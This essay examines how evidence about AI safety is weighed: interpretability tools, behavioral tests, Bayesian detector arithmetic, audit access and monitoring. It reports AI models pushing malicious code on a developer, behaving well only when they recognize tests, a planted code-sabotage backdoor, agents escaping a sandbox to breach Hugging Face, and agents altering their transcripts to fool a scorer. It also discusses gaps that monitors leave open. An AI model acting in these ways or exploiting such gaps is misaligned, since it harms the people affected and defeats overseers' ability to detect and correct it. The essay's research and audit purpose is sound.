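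A model's written reasoning can also stop being independent evidence. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish what its models write in their private reasoning, but a technical error exposed that reasoning to the reward in 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. A model trained that way could learn to write reasoning that graders like, and good-looking reasoning would then add less support to a safety claim that already rests on the model's actions.

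Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their text-writing tool's findings by using other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Varying the prompts is the more independent check because it doesn't depend on reading activations, whereas a second tool that reads them may respond to the same misleading activity as the first.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

One observed failure is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something. Mythos 5 tried to push malicious code on a real developer, so the claim that it never acts against real people is false, whatever its activations showed at the time. Internal evidence may explain why it did so, which matters for preventing another attempt.

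No number of good results can prove "never", though they can limit how often failures occur. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that fails 0.3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. A thousand clean tests are therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. At that rate, a model used a million times a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

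Even this limit applies only if the tests resemble real use. A model might misbehave in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99 percent of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, it will fail 0.1 percent of tests but misbehave 10 percent of the time in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 0.1 percent rate more precisely without revealing the rate in real use.

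Internal tools can point to a problem that the tests didn't provoke. An auditor who finds activity related to AI policy, as some auditing agents did, knows what to ask about next. But a developer who wants to use the absence of such findings as evidence of safety needs to know how often the tool catches the problem when it is there.

### What silence from a detector is worth

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 models have a certain hidden flaw, so that before any test a given model has a 0.1 percent probability of having it. A detector flags 90 percent of flawed models and 1 percent of sound ones. It will flag 90 flawed models and 999 sound ones, so a flagged model has a probability of 90/1,089, or 8.3 percent, of being flawed. Of the 98,911 models it doesn't flag, 10 are flawed, so an unflagged model has a 0.010 percent probability of being flawed.

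The 90 percent detection rate would usually be measured on planted flaws. If the detector catches only 30 percent of the flaws that arise in ordinary training, it will miss 70 of the 100, and finding nothing lowers the probability of a flaw only to 0.071 percent. Someone who trusted the measured rate would think the risk had fallen by nine tenths, when it had fallen by less than a third.

| Result | Probability of a flaw after an alarm | Probability of a flaw after silence |
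|---|---|---|
| One detector that catches 90% | 8.3% | 0.010% |
| One detector that catches 30% | 2.9% | 0.071% |
| Two independent detectors that each catch 90%, with the same result | 89% | 0.001% |

A short formula covers all of these. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by *d*/*f*, and silence multiplies them by

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

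With a detection rate of 30 percent, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds that a model is flawed by about 0.71. If the detector flags flawed and sound models equally often, the ratio is 1 and the absence of a flag is not evidence either way. Nobody knows *d* for natural deception, and even for planted flaws it depends heavily on how researchers planted them, so a report should give a range. If the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 90 percent, the probability that an unflagged model is flawed is between about 0.01 and 0.10 percent.

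The 8.3 percent probability after an alarm is too high to ignore, because it is over 80 times the starting figure. A second alarm would raise it to 89 percent if the detectors were independent, but to only 14 percent if the second detector also went off on half of the sound models that set off the first.

These figures assume one verdict per model. Developers also run detectors on individual answers. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent and errors are independent, a detector run on 100 honest answers has a 63 percent chance of raising at least one alarm. A report that a detector "found signs of deception" therefore means little unless it includes the number of answers tested and the detector's false-alarm rate.

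The starting figure of 0.1 percent is invented, and people's estimates of it for a real model differ by far more than two detectors do. The ratios don't depend on it, so a developer could publish *d* and *f*, along with the kinds of flaw it measured them on, and let readers use their own starting figure.

### The case for looking inside, and the case against relying on it

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the result. They are likely to miss a backdoor, a harmful behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying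 fault. And auditors with only black-box access can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, which could matter if the developer later removes the filter.

Even an auditor who trusts only behavioral evidence has good reason to want white-box access, which includes the model's weights and activations. With it, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a harmful answer, and can retrain the model to see whether it has a dormant harmful ability. Neither method depends on the model recognizing a test or requires anyone to interpret activations, and in both the final evidence is the model's behavior.

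In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that training could give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone having designed it. Such a tendency would be hard to detect, and researchers who can't see what a model is thinking have trouble catching it deceiving people or seeking power. Behavioral tests are weakest in this case, because a model that means to deceive has a reason to pass them.

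The written reasoning that has helped investigators so far may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says this is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more attention to present-day safety work. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators will increasingly have to choose between reading activations and judging by actions alone.

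There is a good argument for judging a system by its actions, because it harms people through what it does. A model can delete a customer's files without any bad intentions, and it deceives nobody if it represents a lie internally but tells the truth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of the system's internals. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". The guarantee holds only for the input the auditor tried, under the conditions of the trial, and a model that recognizes the trial may act differently elsewhere. Still, the argument rightly puts the burden of proof on internal measurements, which become evidence about safety only after someone has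 shown that they predict or change what the model does.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that internal tools will reliably find deception. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". An alarm gives researchers something to investigate, but the absence of one is hard to interpret because the detection rate in the calculation above is unknown. Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. He still thinks the work is worth funding as one of several defenses for the models that come before superintelligence.

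His team has changed its own work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from reverse-engineering whole models to working on concrete problems where the team can measure progress. One of Nanda's examples, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Researchers are still far from a full account of a model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, responding to Cammarata's post, estimated that they understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. It isn't obvious how to calculate such a figure, but what a tool finds in the part they understand doesn't establish what is in the rest.

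By December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, had reported that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The people who build the tools have every reason to want them to succeed, so their assessment is good evidence that nobody should currently base a safety claim on the tools finding no problem.

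Nanda's position seems the best supported for now. Internal tools have turned up leads that a reader of transcripts would have missed, so the evidence for a safety claim should include them. But readers learn very little from a developer's statement that "we looked inside and found no deception" unless the developer also reports how often its tools detect deception when it is present. The problem that Amodei and Lindsey describe has to be addressed before the tools are perfect, so researchers should measure these detection rates while they can still use written reasoning as a check.

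### How developers weigh the evidence

Anthropic's April 2026 report judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report relies mainly on behavioral evidence. It assesses whether the model would attempt something harmful by combining an audit before release, monitored use inside the company, checks on the training data, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly.

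Internal evidence plays a smaller part. Anthropic argues that earlier models would have given warning signs if they had been pursuing dangerous goals, and adds that a "limited amount" of internal investigation provides further reassurance. Internal tools matter more for evaluation awareness. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with it, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. But the company acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that this steering would reliably expose a model that behaves well only in tests. The small effect on deception is therefore another largely negative result from a method whose detection rate is unknown.

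Anthropic's main answer to evaluation awareness is evidence from monitoring the model while its staff use it for real work. It calls this evidence "inherently immune" to the problem, since nobody has to infer from a test how the model behaves at work. This argument is strong for the same kind of work but, as Anthropic acknowledges in its report, weaker for situations that rarely come up. Anthropic also notes that a model could behave well for months, even in real use, to avoid getting caught, but considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

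The report sensibly weighs evidence according to the kind of flaw. An audit counts for more when a model pursues one bad goal almost everywhere, because the audit has many chances to detect it. A model that misbehaves only in narrow circumstances may pass nearly every test because it really is harmless outside those circumstances. For this kind of flaw, Anthropic relies more on internal use and monitoring.

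One of Anthropic's own exercises shows how narrow those circumstances can be. Researchers trained a model to put faults into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit missed this behavior, and nothing in the company's current use triggered it, although Anthropic's monitoring detected it when it did occur. Months of good conduct at work would have accurately shown how the model behaved without such a file, but would have been useless for predicting what it would do once someone introduced one.

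The audit had caught misaligned models in all the earlier exercises, but the researchers had gone to great lengths to make the flaw hard to find in only one of them. In another exercise, a brief review found highly concerning deception in all four flawed models and concerning behavior, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models. Without the comparison models, the reviewers could easily have mistaken some of what they saw for the planted flaw.

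The report is least convincing where Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". Several of them depend on the same premise, that current models are not good at hiding things. If the premise is wrong, the audit could fail, the clean record of earlier models would be weaker evidence, and the monitors would miss more, all at once. The premise does have separate support. For example, Mythos Preview could not reliably keep a password secret through long conversations. But Anthropic can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose, so this evidence partly assumes the premise it is meant to support.

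Outside reviewers can accept a report's conclusion without accepting its methodology. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

A safety case would make such objections easier to state. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, in which each smaller claim has its own evidence. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes something similar for the monitors that watch AI agents inside a company. The claims to support include that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Separating coverage from detection is useful because the two rates multiply. If monitors cover 80 percent of agents'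 work and catch 90 percent of the misconduct they see, they catch 72 percent of all misconduct, and less if agents learn which work is unmonitored and misbehave there. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how well they work, so for now the 90 percent figure would often be a guess.

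### What outside evaluators can see

Checking such claims depends on having access to the model. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, outside audits of the leading models had mostly been black-box, and proposals for audits often did not specify what auditors should be able to see. Companies had lobbied to limit access. In its 2021 comments on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

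Access has since widened. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose evaluators work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Casper and colleagues recommend stating in every audit what access the auditors had. This matters more now that "independent evaluation" covers very different amounts of access.

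A 2026 investigation at OpenAI shows how evidence is weaker when investigators lack an important kind of access. In July, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had written both, so a match between the two would have been weak confirmation. METR also found that the agents had looked into altering their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. It found small, successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed.

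Neither published report mentions any analysis of the model's activations. A bigger obstacle may have been that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They therefore couldn't rerun the incident with one condition changed. Replays of that kind led Anthropic to withdraw its July account of its own incidents. They require a working copy of the model and a record of what it had seen, but no interpretability tools.
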